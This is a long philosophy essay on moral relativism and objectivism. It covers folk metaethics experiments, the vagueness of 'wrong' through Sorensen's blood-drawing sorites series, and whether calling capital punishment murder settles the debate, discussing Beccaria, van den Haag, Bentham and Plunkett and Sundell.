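In Ortcutt's case the two parts are easy to separate. An appraiser relativist can condemn contract killing even in a world where everyone approves of it, but will deny that the people in that world would be making a mistake that doesn't depend on any standards, and neither position sounds monstrous.

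Some objectivists deny that the moral and metaethical parts can be separated. Sepielli argues in *How Relativism Got Meta* that relativism is itself a moral theory about what makes acts right or wrong, and therefore a rival of theories such as utilitarianism. Sepielli compares it to the view of a child who says that morality is whatever his grandmother in Decatur, Illinois, thinks it is. If relativism is a moral theory, anyone who accepts it must accept what it implies about particular acts, and people are right to find some of those implications monstrous.

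In *More on Relativism*, Sepielli quotes the reply of a relativist named Godwin. Godwin holds that utilitarianism assigns rightness and wrongness to acts, because a utilitarian treats an improvement in well-being as a reason to act. He thinks relativism only describes rightness and wrongness as properties that standards assign.

Which of them is correct depends on the kind of relativism. The version Kagan discusses says that people ought to follow the code of their own society. It implies that if the employee's society approved of killing bank managers, he would do nothing wrong by killing one. An objectivist may fairly hold this against the theory, and Bush's complaint fails here because the monstrous answer is part of the view. An appraiser relativist of Godwin's kind isn't committed to that answer. Bush is right about this kind of relativist, and the objectivist should ask the metaethical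 question without using babies as the example.

Erdur concludes, more radically, that both sides are making a moral argument and calling it metaphysics. On this account, objectivists think we should be confident enough in our convictions to condemn slavery wherever it occurs, and relativists think that such confidence has led to great evils. This describes some participants well, but a person can condemn slavery everywhere with complete confidence and still wonder what, if anything, makes the condemnation true.

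### Whether ordinary people accept the independence claim

Enoch predicts that readers will find that they side with the objectivist, and objectivists often claim that common sense supports them. Psychologists have tried to test this claim. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, report three experiments comparing people's answers about ethical statements with their answers about science, convention and taste. They asked the usual question, whether someone who disagreed was mistaken, and also whether the statement had a correct answer at all. According to Beebe's summary, participants treated ethical statements as more objective than statements of convention or taste, and almost as objective as scientific ones.

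But the answers varied greatly with the subject. Wong reports that 68 per cent gave the objectivist answer about the claim that it is wrong to open fire on a crowd of innocent people, compared with 8 per cent for assisted death and 2 per cent for abortion and stem cell research. Even for the shooting, about a third did not give the objectivist answer. The participants were undergraduate and graduate students, and Wong, who has taught for decades, suspects that students' attitudes have changed.

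Wong thinks objectivist philosophers should also worry about the attitudes of people who share their view. Participants who gave objectivist answers were less interested in why others disagreed with them. They tended to doubt that anyone really did disagree, or to blame a moral defect in the other person. This is evidence about how people hold their opinions, but it doesn't count against objectivism, since people can be dogmatic about the age of the Earth and still be right.

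Goodwin and Darley's method does not quite test the independence claim, because the person who disagrees in their experiments is another participant, who presumably shares most of the same standards. An appraiser relativist could say that a fellow student who approves of shooting into a crowd is mistaken by the standards the two of them share.

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues tried to remove this difficulty by changing who disagreed. Joshua Knobe, a member of the team, explains their reasoning in *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). Earlier studies had linked relativist answers to age, personality and ways of thinking, and the team suspected that all three links arose because people move towards relativism as they open their minds to other perspectives.

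In six studies, participants considered disagreements about acts such as killing one's child for being unattractive. One person in the disagreement was a classmate. The other came from the same culture, from an isolated warrior people with very different values, or from an extraterrestrial species that cared mainly about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. They gave objectivist answers when both people came from their own culture, and increasingly relativist answers as the second person's way of life became stranger.

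If the team is right, many people who seem to be objectivists have only been thinking about their neighbours, and would not insist that the extraterrestrials were mistaken. Their answers would fit appraiser relativism quite well.

*Folk moral objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) offers a more mundane explanation. Participants may doubt that the extraterrestrial understands what it is judging. A being that cares only about pentagons may not grasp that a killing harms a child, or that the harm is unjust. In that case it is not disagreeing with the classmate, and it resembles the brain-damaged man in Lomasky's example more than the employee of Murder, Incorporated. When Sousa and colleagues varied whether the alien could understand the harmful action, and made other changes to the design, they found high rates of objectivism. In two further studies they varied how unjust the harm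 seemed, and the results supported their explanation. Goodwin, whose earlier paper started much of this research, was a co-author.

These results support objectivists about the clearest cases, in which someone knowingly inflicts an unjust harm. The employee of Murder, Incorporated is one such case, since he knows what it is for a man to die and doesn't mind.

Other studies examine why people give objectivist answers to some questions and not to others. In 2020 Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols examined the link between objectivist answers and perceived consensus, which Goodwin and Darley had already noticed. In several experiments they found that people tend to infer that a claim is true for everyone if nearly everyone accepts it, and are readier to think its truth is relative if opinion is divided. Ayars and Nichols regard this use of agreement as evidence as a reasonable way to learn, and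 it explains why people are objectivists about shooting into a crowd and not about abortion.

But agreement is weak evidence for the independence claim in particular. We can infer little about what would be true if everyone approved of contract killing from the fact that almost everyone condemns it, and a relativist can explain the agreement by the needs that all societies share. Objectivist answers may also come partly from anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites work by David Rose and Nichols in which the desire to punish wrongdoers made people more objectivist. If anger at a murderer helps produce the conviction that murder is wrong for everyone, the strength of that conviction is weaker evidence that it is true.

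Bush and Moss (2020) raise a deeper doubt in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*. They argue that most participants do not interpret the questions as being about the nature of moral truth, or at least not as the researchers intend. Someone who says that two people could both be right about abortion may mean that the issue is difficult, that both have good reasons, or that it is rude to call others mistaken. Someone who insists that one of them must be wrong about a murder may just be condemning the murder. Bush and Moss conclude that existing methods do not reliably measure what people believe about metaethics. If so, the 68 per cent who gave the objectivist answer about the shooting were not necessarily objectivists, nor were the rest necessarily relativists.

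Their criticism seems too strong to me if it means the studies show nothing, because the answers change in orderly ways when researchers change the cases.

The changes show that people treat murder and abortion differently, but not that they have a theory about why. Moss et al. (2025) explore another explanation, that people give objectivist or relativist answers partly to signal how much disagreement they will tolerate. On that account, someone who says that Ortcutt's killer must be wrong, whatever his group thinks, is refusing to tolerate the killing, and an appraiser relativist refuses to tolerate it too.

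## Drawing blood, one millilitre at a time: truth when a word has no sharp edge

Nobody hesitates to call the killing of Ortcutt wrong, but there are many other acts that even a careful person cannot classify as wrong or not wrong. A relativist may take this as a sign that there is no universal truth about wrongness. The philosopher Roy Sorensen devised a series of such acts in 1990, and Constantinescu uses it in *Moral Vagueness* to show that the word "wrong" is vague.

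It is definitely wrong to draw 5,000 millilitres of blood from a person for tests, because that is roughly all the blood an adult has and the person would die. If a single millilitre never makes the difference between right and wrong, it is also wrong to draw 4,999, and 4,998, and so on down to one. Yet a nurse who draws one millilitre from a willing patient does nothing wrong.

When a man fired into a house he thought empty, people were unsure whether to call it murder but had no doubt that it was wrong. In Sorensen's series, they are unsure whether the word "wrong" applies.

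### The sorites paradox

Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because an ancient version asked how many grains of sand make one. The argument runs:

1. It is wrong to draw 5,000 millilitres.
2. If it is wrong to draw some amount, it is wrong to draw one millilitre less.
3. So it is wrong to draw one millilitre.

The conclusion is false, although it follows from premises that both look true. The same reasoning works upwards. Drawing one millilitre is not wrong, and one more never matters, so it is not wrong to drain the patient completely. The assumption that one millilitre never matters leads to both results, so it must be mistaken somewhere.

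It is harder to say where the argument fails. If the second premise is false, then by ordinary logic there is some amount that is wrong to draw even though one millilitre less is not. Perhaps drawing 1,212 millilitres is wrong and drawing 1,211 is fine. Hardly anyone believes there is such a line, which is why philosophers call the argument a paradox and not simply a mistake.

The paradox gives us no reason to doubt the two ends of the series. We know the argument has failed because we are more certain of the difference between a blood test and bleeding someone to death than of the principle about single millilitres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a parallel argument that a hundred-year-old is a child, since nobody stops being a child in a single day. That argument doesn't make anyone doubt that there are children.

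Better information can settle some unclear cases. Murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. A doctor can likewise find out how much blood a particular patient can safely lose. But we could know every medical fact about the patient, and what the tests are for, and still be unable to say whether drawing some amounts would be wrong.

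Choices about life and death produce similar series. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, observes that you may save a friend at the expense of a few strangers but not of very many, and that no exact number seems to mark the limit. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, points out that you may not amputate someone's arm to save one life, but you may to save a billion.

Some moral theories rule out such cases. Schoenfield's example is a utilitarianism that always requires the act that produces the most pleasure, provided there is always an exact answer about which act that is. Someone who accepts that theory will think the blood series has a sharp line that we are bad at finding.

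### A rule that is definite at its centre

In 1958 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids driving a car there, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the settled cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, the word for the half-shadow around a full shadow. Bertrand Russell and the American judge Benjamin Cardozo had already used the image in the 1920s (Endicott 1997, *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*). Hart thought that a judge who has to rule on the roller skates must partly make the law, because the words do not settle the matter.

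Someone who bleeds a patient to death can't defend the act by pointing out that nobody is sure about taking 1,200 millilitres, just as a motorist who drives across the lawn can't escape the fine because it's unclear whether roller skates count as vehicles.

Hart's critics doubted that words have a core at all. Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller's example shows that a rule's purpose helps to determine its core, but not that the core is empty, since on any plausible purpose the rule would forbid racing cars past the picnic tables. Endicott examines legal theorists who seem to hold that words never apply definitely, and concludes that none of them really holds this, because they all concede that there are clear cases.

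More precise wording does not remove every doubt. Endicott quotes an Ontario regulation that forbade taking a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long, and asks what a hunter should do about a frog with one tibia longer than that and one shorter.

The model fits morality imperfectly, because a legislature or a court can settle a doubtful legal case by decision, and a doubtful moral case can't be settled that way. A hospital can forbid its staff to draw more than 500 millilitres for tests, but nobody thinks the rule makes 501 millilitres the point at which drawing blood becomes wrong.

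A relativist can accept Hart's model too, since a society's standards can have a core and a penumbra like any other rules. The model therefore gives objectivists no argument against relativism. It does rebut the argument that because "wrong" or "murder" has blurred edges, nothing is definitely wrong or definitely murder.

### The vagueness defence

Some objectivists go further and use vagueness to explain moral disagreement. Radical disagreements, which would survive full information and good reasoning, seem to count against objectivism because we expect ideal inquirers to agree eventually about matters of fact. Russ Shafer-Landau replied in 1994 that this expectation assumes every moral question has an answer. If some questions have none, even ideal judges will fail to agree on them, because there is "no uniquely correct assessment awaiting discovery".

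Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion in *On What Matters* (2011). A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but for some men in between, it is neither true that they are bald nor true that they are not. Parfit thought the same may be true of whether some acts are wrong. People who argue about such an act "mistakenly assume that this act must either be, or not be, wrong", and might stop disagreeing if they gave up that assumption.

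Constantinescu calls this the vagueness defence. An objectivist gives up little by accepting it, since objectivism is only the claim that some moral judgments are true for everyone. It does not beg the question either, because the objectivist is not trying to prove objectivism from the blood series, only arguing that we would hesitate over 1,200 millilitres even if objectivism were true, so the hesitation is no evidence against it.

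### Whether a borderline judgment is true

Suppose that 1,200 millilitres is a borderline amount. Philosophers disagree about the status of the sentence "Drawing 1,200 millilitres is wrong". Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, sorts their answers into five, and each comes with its own account of how the sorites argument fails:

| View | "Drawing 1,200 millilitres is wrong" | How the sorites argument fails |
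|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Neither true nor false | The premise about one millilitre is false, but no particular amount is the one that makes it false |
| Degrees | Partly true | Each step is very nearly true, and the small losses add up |
| Unknowable | True or false, but we cannot know which | One step is false, and we cannot know which |
| Gluts | Both true and false | Steps among the borderline amounts do not guarantee their conclusions |
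| Indeterminate | True or false, but it is indeterminate which | One step is false, but it is indeterminate which |

The view that there are gaps has a clear basis, though it sounds paradoxical. We could reasonably draw the line at 900 millilitres, or 1,100, or 1,500. Philosophers called supervaluationists count a sentence as true only if it is true wherever we reasonably draw the line. "Drawing 5,000 millilitres is wrong" passes this test. "Drawing 1,200 millilitres is wrong" is true if we draw the line at 900 or 1,100 but false if we draw it at 1,500, so supervaluationists count it as neither true nor false. "There is a line somewhere" is true, because every way of drawing the line puts it somewhere, although no particular amount is the right place.

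The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the unknowable view, usually called epistemicism. He thinks every vague word has a sharp boundary. We cannot know where the boundary of "bald" lies, because it depends on how everyone uses the word, and a slight change in usage would move it. So someone who guessed the right number of hairs still would not know it, because they could easily have been wrong.

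Shafer-Landau and Parfit's explanation of disagreement requires some moral questions to have no answer, so it fits the gap view best. An epistemicist would have to say that people disagree about borderline acts because nobody can discover the answer. On all five views, "Drawing 5,000 millilitres is wrong" is simply true. An objectivist may add that it is true for everyone, and a relativist that it is true by the relevant standards, but no theory of vagueness shows which of them is right.

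### Constantinescu's dilemma

Constantinescu finds the vagueness defence plausible at first sight but argues that non-naturalist objectivists, including Shafer-Landau, cannot use it. They believe that wrongness is a property of its own kind, which does not depend on what anyone thinks and cannot be reduced to natural properties such as causing pain. Constantinescu argues that such a property must be either vague or sharp, and that both possibilities cause problems for non-naturalists.

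There are two main accounts of how wrongness could be vague. On the first, speakers' conventions settle what falls within the blurred region, so wrongness depends partly on us. On the second, a vague property covers a range of exact ones, as "blue" covers many exact shades. Wrongness may then be just a long list of exact natural properties, and not a property of its own kind. A non-naturalist can answer that the exact properties are themselves moral, but must then defend the claim that there are sharp moral properties.

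Constantinescu argues against sharp moral boundaries by imagining Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend the weekend with his family but leaves them to help a distraught patient. If the boundary is sharp, Abe might be allowed to stay with the patient for exactly four hours, yet act wrongly by staying a nanosecond longer. Even a perfect reasoner with our limited powers of discrimination could not find the line. But non-naturalists usually hold that moral facts give people reasons to act, and Constantinescu doubts that something can be a reason if nobody could ever use it as a justification. He also objects that such a small natural difference cannot make a great moral one, just as a pencil can't go from long to short by losing a nanometre.

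The objection about size is the weaker of the two, because an act just beyond the line could be very slightly wrong and deserve hardly more blame than one just inside it. The objection about reasons is harder to answer, although Sorensen has argued that people can have obligations they cannot know about.

Constantinescu allows that both difficulties might be overcome. The dilemma also leaves other objectivists free to use the vagueness defence. Those who identify wrongness with some combination of natural properties can accept that this combination is only a list.

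### Schoenfield on where the vagueness lies

Schoenfield illustrates the problem with an apple. In 1924 James Hutton Kidd bred a variety whose colour he could not classify, and it went on sale as Kidd's Orange Red. Nobody worries about whether the apple is really red, because the question seems to be only about how we use the word, but people do worry about whether an act is permissible, even when it is a borderline case.

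Schoenfield argues by elimination that moral vagueness cannot be merely a matter of words, at least if moral realism is true. Realism here means a strong form of objectivism, on which moral properties are part of the basic structure of the world.

Suppose first that usage fixes the boundaries of "permissible", as it does those of "red". In Schoenfield's example, Cheryl and her partner agonise over whether it would be permissible for her to have an abortion at 150 days. An anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word. They study the data all night and discover that the abortion is permissible on every precise meaning that fits the data. They are relieved, but they have not found out what they wanted to know. A realist cannot accept that surveys of usage settle moral questions.

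Williamson's explanation of why we cannot know the boundary fails for the same reason, since it also assumes that small changes in usage would move the boundary. The remaining possibility is that "permissible" keeps its meaning when usage shifts a little. Schoenfield argues that the vagueness would then remain even if we knew everything and spoke a language perfectly suited to describing the world, and so must lie in the world itself.

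The argument does not refute objectivism, and Schoenfield finds both realism and vagueness in the world plausible. But many philosophers think that only descriptions can be vague, and they could use the argument to reject realism. Cheryl's story is also a problem for simple relativists. If an act is permissible whenever the prevailing code allows it, a good enough survey of her community's moral opinions would answer her question.

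Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that a realist can keep the vagueness in language. On Sud's account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to respond in certain ways, such as by blaming people who do things we call wrong. Suppose one exact property begins at 1,200 millilitres and another at 1,201. It would be incredible to claim that blame is a more rational response to one than to the other, so it is indeterminate which one "wrong" refers to. The same would be true in a community that applied "wrong" a little more freely, because the word gets its meaning from its role in blaming people, not from which acts they apply it to. The anthropologist's data would therefore not help Cheryl.

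Sud's reply works as a defence of consistency, but it requires the realist to believe in a great many exact moral properties that differ by a millilitre, which Sud admits is not particularly attractive. The realist could instead defend sharp boundaries, as Hawthorne (2022) does in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, which aims to show that recent arguments against an epistemicist treatment of moral vagueness fail.

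### Whether moral questions always have answers

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher and Hart's best-known critic, rejected the premise of the vagueness defence. He had long argued that legal questions have right answers even when lawyers disagree about them, and in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) he extended this view to ethics. Dworkin thought that when we can't decide whether an act is wrong, we are entitled to conclude only that we are uncertain. He held that saying there is no answer is a further moral claim that needs its own argument.

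People can give up on a question too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the old puzzle of where a snake's tail begins. An anatomist can answer it by finding the end of the rib cage, though the question sounds unanswerable. The length of the debate over abortion is likewise no reason for an objectivist to call its morality indeterminate.

Dworkin's warning has less force in the blood series. Once we have fixed the patient's health and the purpose of the tests, we can't imagine what would favour a line at 1,211 millilitres over one at 1,212. That is some reason to think there is no right answer about where the line falls, though an epistemicist will still take it as a sign of our ignorance.

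### What an expressivist can say

Borderline cases are also a problem for expressivists, as Sorensen argued in 1990 in the article that introduced the blood series. If moral sentences only express attitudes and are never true or false, it is hard to explain how "Drawing 1,200 millilitres is wrong" is borderline and "Drawing 5,000 millilitres is wrong" is clear.

Expressivists today usually answer that calling a moral sentence true just repeats it, so "It is true that cruelty is wrong" means no more than "Cruelty is wrong". Gamester points out that this does not solve the problem by itself and may make it worse. Suppose that "Drawing 1,200 millilitres is wrong" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the expressivist's rule implies that drawing that amount is not wrong. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts the supposition.

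Gamester proposes that expressivists instead ask what a person is thinking when they regard a moral question as indeterminate. On this proposal, the person thinks that the non-moral facts, judged by the correct moral principles, do not justify a verdict either way. That is a moral judgment, so expressivists can explain it as they explain other moral judgments.

Gamester then offers a test. A verdict is stable if a person would keep it through every change they regard as an improvement in their own moral thinking. A moral judgment is determinately correct if it is the only stable verdict any reasonable inquirer could reach on the question. If no verdict is stable, the question is indeterminate. This last case describes the blood series well, because a sensible person who went on thinking about 1,200 millilitres would probably keep wavering or never form an opinion.

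More surprisingly, the test also makes a question indeterminate when two reasonable people would reach opposite verdicts and each would keep theirs permanently. Gamester argues that preferring one verdict without a reason would be arbitrary. Gamester admits that the test risks making too many questions indeterminate, and suggests that anyone who thinks it does should count fewer people as reasonable.

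### Confidence on both sides

The vagueness defence explains hesitation much better than it explains confident disagreement. When we learn that a case is borderline, we normally become less sure about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a detective who concedes that a suspect's act is borderline murder and so can no longer believe that it is murder. It concludes that both sides of a dispute should become agnostic when no inquiry could settle the case. Two doctors who quarrel about 1,200 millilitres might well become agnostic.

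People who disagree about executions or about killing in war seldom react like this. If Parfit's explanation applied to them, neither the opponent who calls an execution wrong nor the supporter who calls it just would be saying something true. Both sides would reject that. An objectivist who makes this claim is taking a third position in the dispute, and must defend it with moral arguments, not just by observing that "wrong" is vague.

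The two kinds of disagreement also differ in structure. The doctors agree that drawing 5,000 millilitres is wrong and drawing one is harmless, and disagree only about where to stop. Now suppose a third person believes that nobody may ever shed human blood, even for tests. This person is as sure that drawing one millilitre is wrong as the doctors are that it isn't. Vagueness can't explain this disagreement, because one millilitre is far from the doctors' borderline cases.

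An objectivist could follow Gamester and call such a standoff indeterminate if both sides are reasonable. But Gamester notes that expressivists sympathetic to relativism could say that each side is right relative to its own outlook. Vagueness gives no reason to prefer the objectivist's description, since neither side is hesitating.

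## Capital punishment: whether calling an execution murder settles anything

Opponents of the death penalty are usually as sure of their view as supporters are of theirs, and some of them think that a short argument settles the matter:

1. Murder is wrong.
2. An execution is murder.
3. So executions are wrong.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, and the conclusion follows if "murder" has the same meaning throughout. Whether the argument begs the question against a supporter of capital punishment depends on whether "murder" means wrongful, unlawful or intentional killing.

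If "murder" means wrongful killing, the premise that murder is wrong is true by definition, and the premise that an execution is murder amounts to the claim that an execution is a wrongful killing. The second premise therefore restates the conclusion and begs the question. A supporter of capital punishment who hears the argument learns only that the speaker thinks executions are wrong.

If "murder" means unlawful killing, the second premise is false whenever a court has passed a death sentence under a valid statute, because the killing is then lawful. American opponents of capital punishment sometimes answer that the statutes are invalid because the Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. Even if they are right, that would not show that executions are unlawful in a country whose constitution allows them.

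If "murder" means intentional killing, the second premise is hard to deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capital Punishment* refers to "the state's deliberate killing of identified offenders", a neutral description that supporters can accept. But the first premise now condemns every intentional killing, which begs the question against supporters of executions, who think some intentional killings are right. A strict pacifist who had reached that premise on other grounds could use the argument without circularity, but most opponents of executions are not pacifists. If they would let a police officer shoot a gunman about to fire into a crowd, they have to explain why that killing is an exception and an execution is not, and that explanation would be their real argument.

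The argument seems stronger than it is because a listener can take "murder" to mean wrongful killing in the first premise and intentional killing in the second. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion no longer follows.

Supporters of capital punishment sometimes make a similar mistake in reverse. They argue that murder is the killing of an innocent person, that a convicted murderer is not innocent, and that an execution is therefore not murder. If the courts have convicted the right person, this follows from their definition, but it shows only that the word "murder" does not apply. A killing can be wrong without being murder, as when a driver looking at a phone kills a cyclist.

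### Beccaria's charge

In the most famous version of the charge, the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria asked in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) whether it was not absurd that laws which punish homicide should "publicly commit murder themselves". Sassi (2024) summarises this as a moral argument that the state cannot forbid murder and then commit it. In context, though, Beccaria's question supports a claim about consequences, that executions set an example of barbarity. He imagined criminals watching a judge indifferently send a man to his death and concluding that killing could not be so terrible.

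Beccaria did not use the word "murder" consistently. He called the executioner an innocent servant of the public will and compared him to a good soldier, but a man who knowingly commits a murder is not innocent. He also allowed that a nation in danger of losing its liberty might need to kill a prisoner whose connections made him dangerous even in captivity. So he probably did not think every execution was murder in the full sense.

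Beccaria had a better argument that executions are illegitimate. He believed that laws get their authority from the small portions of liberty that individuals give up to live in peace, and that nobody would give others the right to kill them. This argument does not beg the question, because a person can accept its premises before forming any opinion about executions. But it is open to dispute. Rousseau had argued two years earlier that people who want protection from murderers consent to die if they become murderers themselves.

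### Van den Haag's reply

Ernest van den Haag's *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986) gives the standard reply to Beccaria. Nobody thinks that imprisonment legitimises kidnapping or that fines legitimise robbery, although each punishment physically resembles the crime. A kidnapper locks up someone who has done nothing to deserve it, while a prison sentence is "a lawful and deserved punishment for an unlawful act". Van den Haag holds that an execution differs from a murder in the same way.

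Van den Haag's reply refutes anyone who relies only on the resemblance between execution and murder, because the same reasoning would condemn every punishment. But he also has to show that executions are justified, and for that he depends on the words "lawful" and "deserved". "Lawful" doesn't help him against a moral objection. In Beccaria's time English courts lawfully hanged people for stealing from shops, and van den Haag would hardly conclude that this was right.

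The argument therefore depends on whether prisoners deserve execution, which opponents of the death penalty deny. Van den Haag justifies executions by calling them deserved, but this gives opponents no reason to change their minds, just as Beccaria's condemnation of executions as murder gives supporters none.

Van den Haag tries to support his choice of word by arguing that a murderer who knew the penalty volunteered to risk it, and so cannot complain of injustice. But the same argument applies to the English shoplifter, who also knew the penalty. Van den Haag sees the difficulty and adds in a note that a threat justifies a punishment only if the threat is itself warranted, which excludes threats altogether disproportionate to their purpose. A supporter must then show that death is a proportionate penalty for murder, which opponents dispute. He says that the belief that death is always excessive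 "can be neither corroborated nor refuted", but the same is true of his own belief that death is a fitting punishment for murder.

Even if van den Haag is right about what murderers deserve, it does not follow that the state may kill them. In a 1985 reply, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued that a torturer may deserve torture, but a civilised state should still refuse to inflict it. He thought states should refuse to execute murderers for the same kind of reason.

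States sometimes execute innocent people. Van den Haag cites a survey by Hugo Bedau and Michael Radelet finding that 35 of about 7,000 people executed in the United States between 1900 and 1985 were innocent of capital crimes. He doubts some of the cases but accepts that such mistakes will happen, and compares them to the accidental deaths of bystanders in trucking and construction. The comparison is weak, because those deaths are accidents and an executioner means to kill the prisoner. If murder is the intentional killing of an innocent person, these executions fit the definition, although the executioners believed that the prisoners were guilty.

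### Words that already contain a verdict

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, called words like "murder" and "deserved" question-begging appellatives when people use them in this way. Some words, such as "desire" and "habit", name a thing without judging it, while others, such as "industry" and "avarice", also praise or condemn it. Bentham observed that a person who uses a word of praise or blame also implies that the thing deserves approval or disapproval. That claim usually needs proof, but listeners often forget to ask for it because the speaker never states the claim.

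Bentham also described a method for attacking a proposal without arguing against it. The speaker uses a more general word that undeniably covers the proposal and already has a bad name. His example is calling an improvement an "innovation". An improvement is certainly new, so the word is hard to prove wrong, and listeners supply the disapproval themselves. Calling an execution murder works the same way if the speaker can say, when challenged, that "murder" only means intentional killing. Bentham was not defending executions, which he came to oppose altogether.

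The blogger Scott Alexander described much the same mistake in 2012 and called it the noncentral fallacy. Someone commits it by putting a thing in a category whose typical members provoke a strong reaction, then expecting the same reaction to the thing itself, even though it is atypical. For example, an opponent of a statue of Martin Luther King might object that King was a criminal. King did break a law against protesting, but people dislike criminals because they think of muggers and bank robbers, who are greedy and hurt innocent people.

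"Capital punishment is murder" is one of Alexander's examples. He says a typical murder does only harm, whereas supporters believe executions may reduce crime or do some other good. The accusation is effective partly because it is awkward to answer. A supporter who replies that executions are the good kind of murder sounds absurd, so supporters tend to argue about the word instead, and the discussion never reaches the reasons for and against executions.

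Alexander is right that the label proves nothing. But the comparison with King is less apt than it looks, because an execution shares many of the features that make an ordinary murder terrible. Usually the prisoner wants to live, and the execution ends their hopes and leaves a family to grieve. An opponent of capital punishment who calls it murder may mean that these features are what matter, and that people overlook them because a government does the killing.

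The blog post *Defending the non-central fallacy* argues that people who say one thing is really another, such as that an execution is murder, usually mean that on reflection it belongs in a morally important category and that we should treat it more like the other members. The post's model is the philosopher Michael Huemer's claim that taxation is theft. Because some thefts are justified, Huemer does not conclude that all taxation is wrong, only that governments need the kind of reason that would justify a theft. Similarly, we would not excuse an ordinary killer who said that his victim was evil, so perhaps we should be suspicious when a state gives that reason for an execution.

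This version of the argument is better, since nobody has to accept at the start that executions are wrong. But it seems to prove too much. We would not excuse a man for keeping his neighbour in a cellar for ten years, even if the neighbour was evil, yet most opponents of the death penalty accept prisons. A state can offer things that a private killer or jailer can't, such as a trial, a right of appeal and a law that everyone could know in advance. Opponents therefore need to explain why these are enough to justify prison but not execution. They might say that a state can release a wrongly convicted prisoner but can't revive an executed one, or that prison protects the public just as well.

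Once they have given such a reason, the word "murder" adds nothing to their argument. A reader who commented on the post made the general point that if someone can explain why a similarity matters, the explanation is an argument that does not depend on the similarity.

### Disputes about how to use a word

The dispute over the word "murder" may matter more than it has seemed to so far. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree when they use it, because they are negotiating how to use it.

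Their simplest example concerns two cooks who taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by a different standard of spiciness. They still disagree, because the label affects what they do next. If both call the chili spicy, neither will add more pepper. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of exchange a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a dispute, often unspoken, about how people ought to use a word.

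In a case closer to executions, one person says that waterboarding is torture and another denies it. Suppose the first follows the United Nations and counts as torture any severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The second follows a former US Justice Department definition, which requires pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. Each speaks truly by their own definition. But governments decide how to treat prisoners partly by asking what counts as torture, so there is a serious question about which definition is better for that purpose.

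For Plunkett and Sundell, two people disagree if they accept things that cannot reasonably be accepted together, even if they do not assert and deny the same sentence with the same meaning. "We should use 'torture' so that it covers waterboarding" and "We should not" conflict as directly as opposing opinions about the facts.

An argument about whether executions are murder may be a negotiation of this kind. Suppose an opponent uses "murder" for any planned killing of a defenceless person, and a supporter uses it only for unlawful killing. Both can know all the facts of an execution, and both can speak truly. They still disagree about which killings should be called by the word their society reserves for its gravest crime, and people who apply that word to executions will find it harder to tolerate them. Following the advice to replace "murder" with two separate terms would make their meanings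 clear but wouldn't end the dispute, because each side wants the powerful word for its own use.

If both people use "murder" to mean wrongful killing, however, they disagree about whether an execution is wrong, and we don't need a special theory of words to explain their dispute. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The execution case supports at least the claim that they are not necessary. Plunkett and Sundell could agree, since they present their analysis as one good candidate for explaining such disputes and do not claim that it fits every case. They also distinguish what a dispute is about from why people care about it. Two people may argue about whether "athlete" covers a racehorse because they disagree about whether horses deserve that kind of honour.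 Similarly, people argue about "murder" because they disagree about what a state may do to a prisoner.

### Whether facts would settle the dispute

Some of that disagreement may come from different beliefs about the facts, as it does when peoples treat their aged parents differently. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, traces public support to the belief that some crimes are so offensive that death is a fitting punishment whatever else it achieves, and to the belief that the death penalty deters potential offenders. It is hard to see how statistics could refute the first belief. They could refute the second, but in 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the existing studies did not show whether the death penalty raises the murder rate, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged.

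In *Furman v. Georgia* in 1972, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it shocking if they knew more. Researchers have drawn three claims from his opinion, which they call the Marshall hypotheses. As Cochran states them, people who know more about the death penalty support it less, giving people information about it turns them against it, and information will not affect those who support it as retribution.

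Vidmar and Sarat (1976) reported the first test in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. They surveyed about 180 adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, before and after giving them essays to read. The essays covered whether the death penalty deters crime, how executions take place, both topics, or an unrelated subject. Support for the death penalty fell among those who read about deterrence, and people with strongly retributive views changed less. Marshall stood by his earlier opinion and cited the study in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, the decision that let executions resume.

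Later tests gave less support to his view. The criminologist Robert Bohm and colleagues compared students who took a semester-long course on the death penalty with students in other courses. Support fell among those who took the course, but two to three years later their opinions had largely returned to where they began. Many of the tests, including Cox's *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes* (2010), also rely on students, whose opinions may be less settled than other people's.

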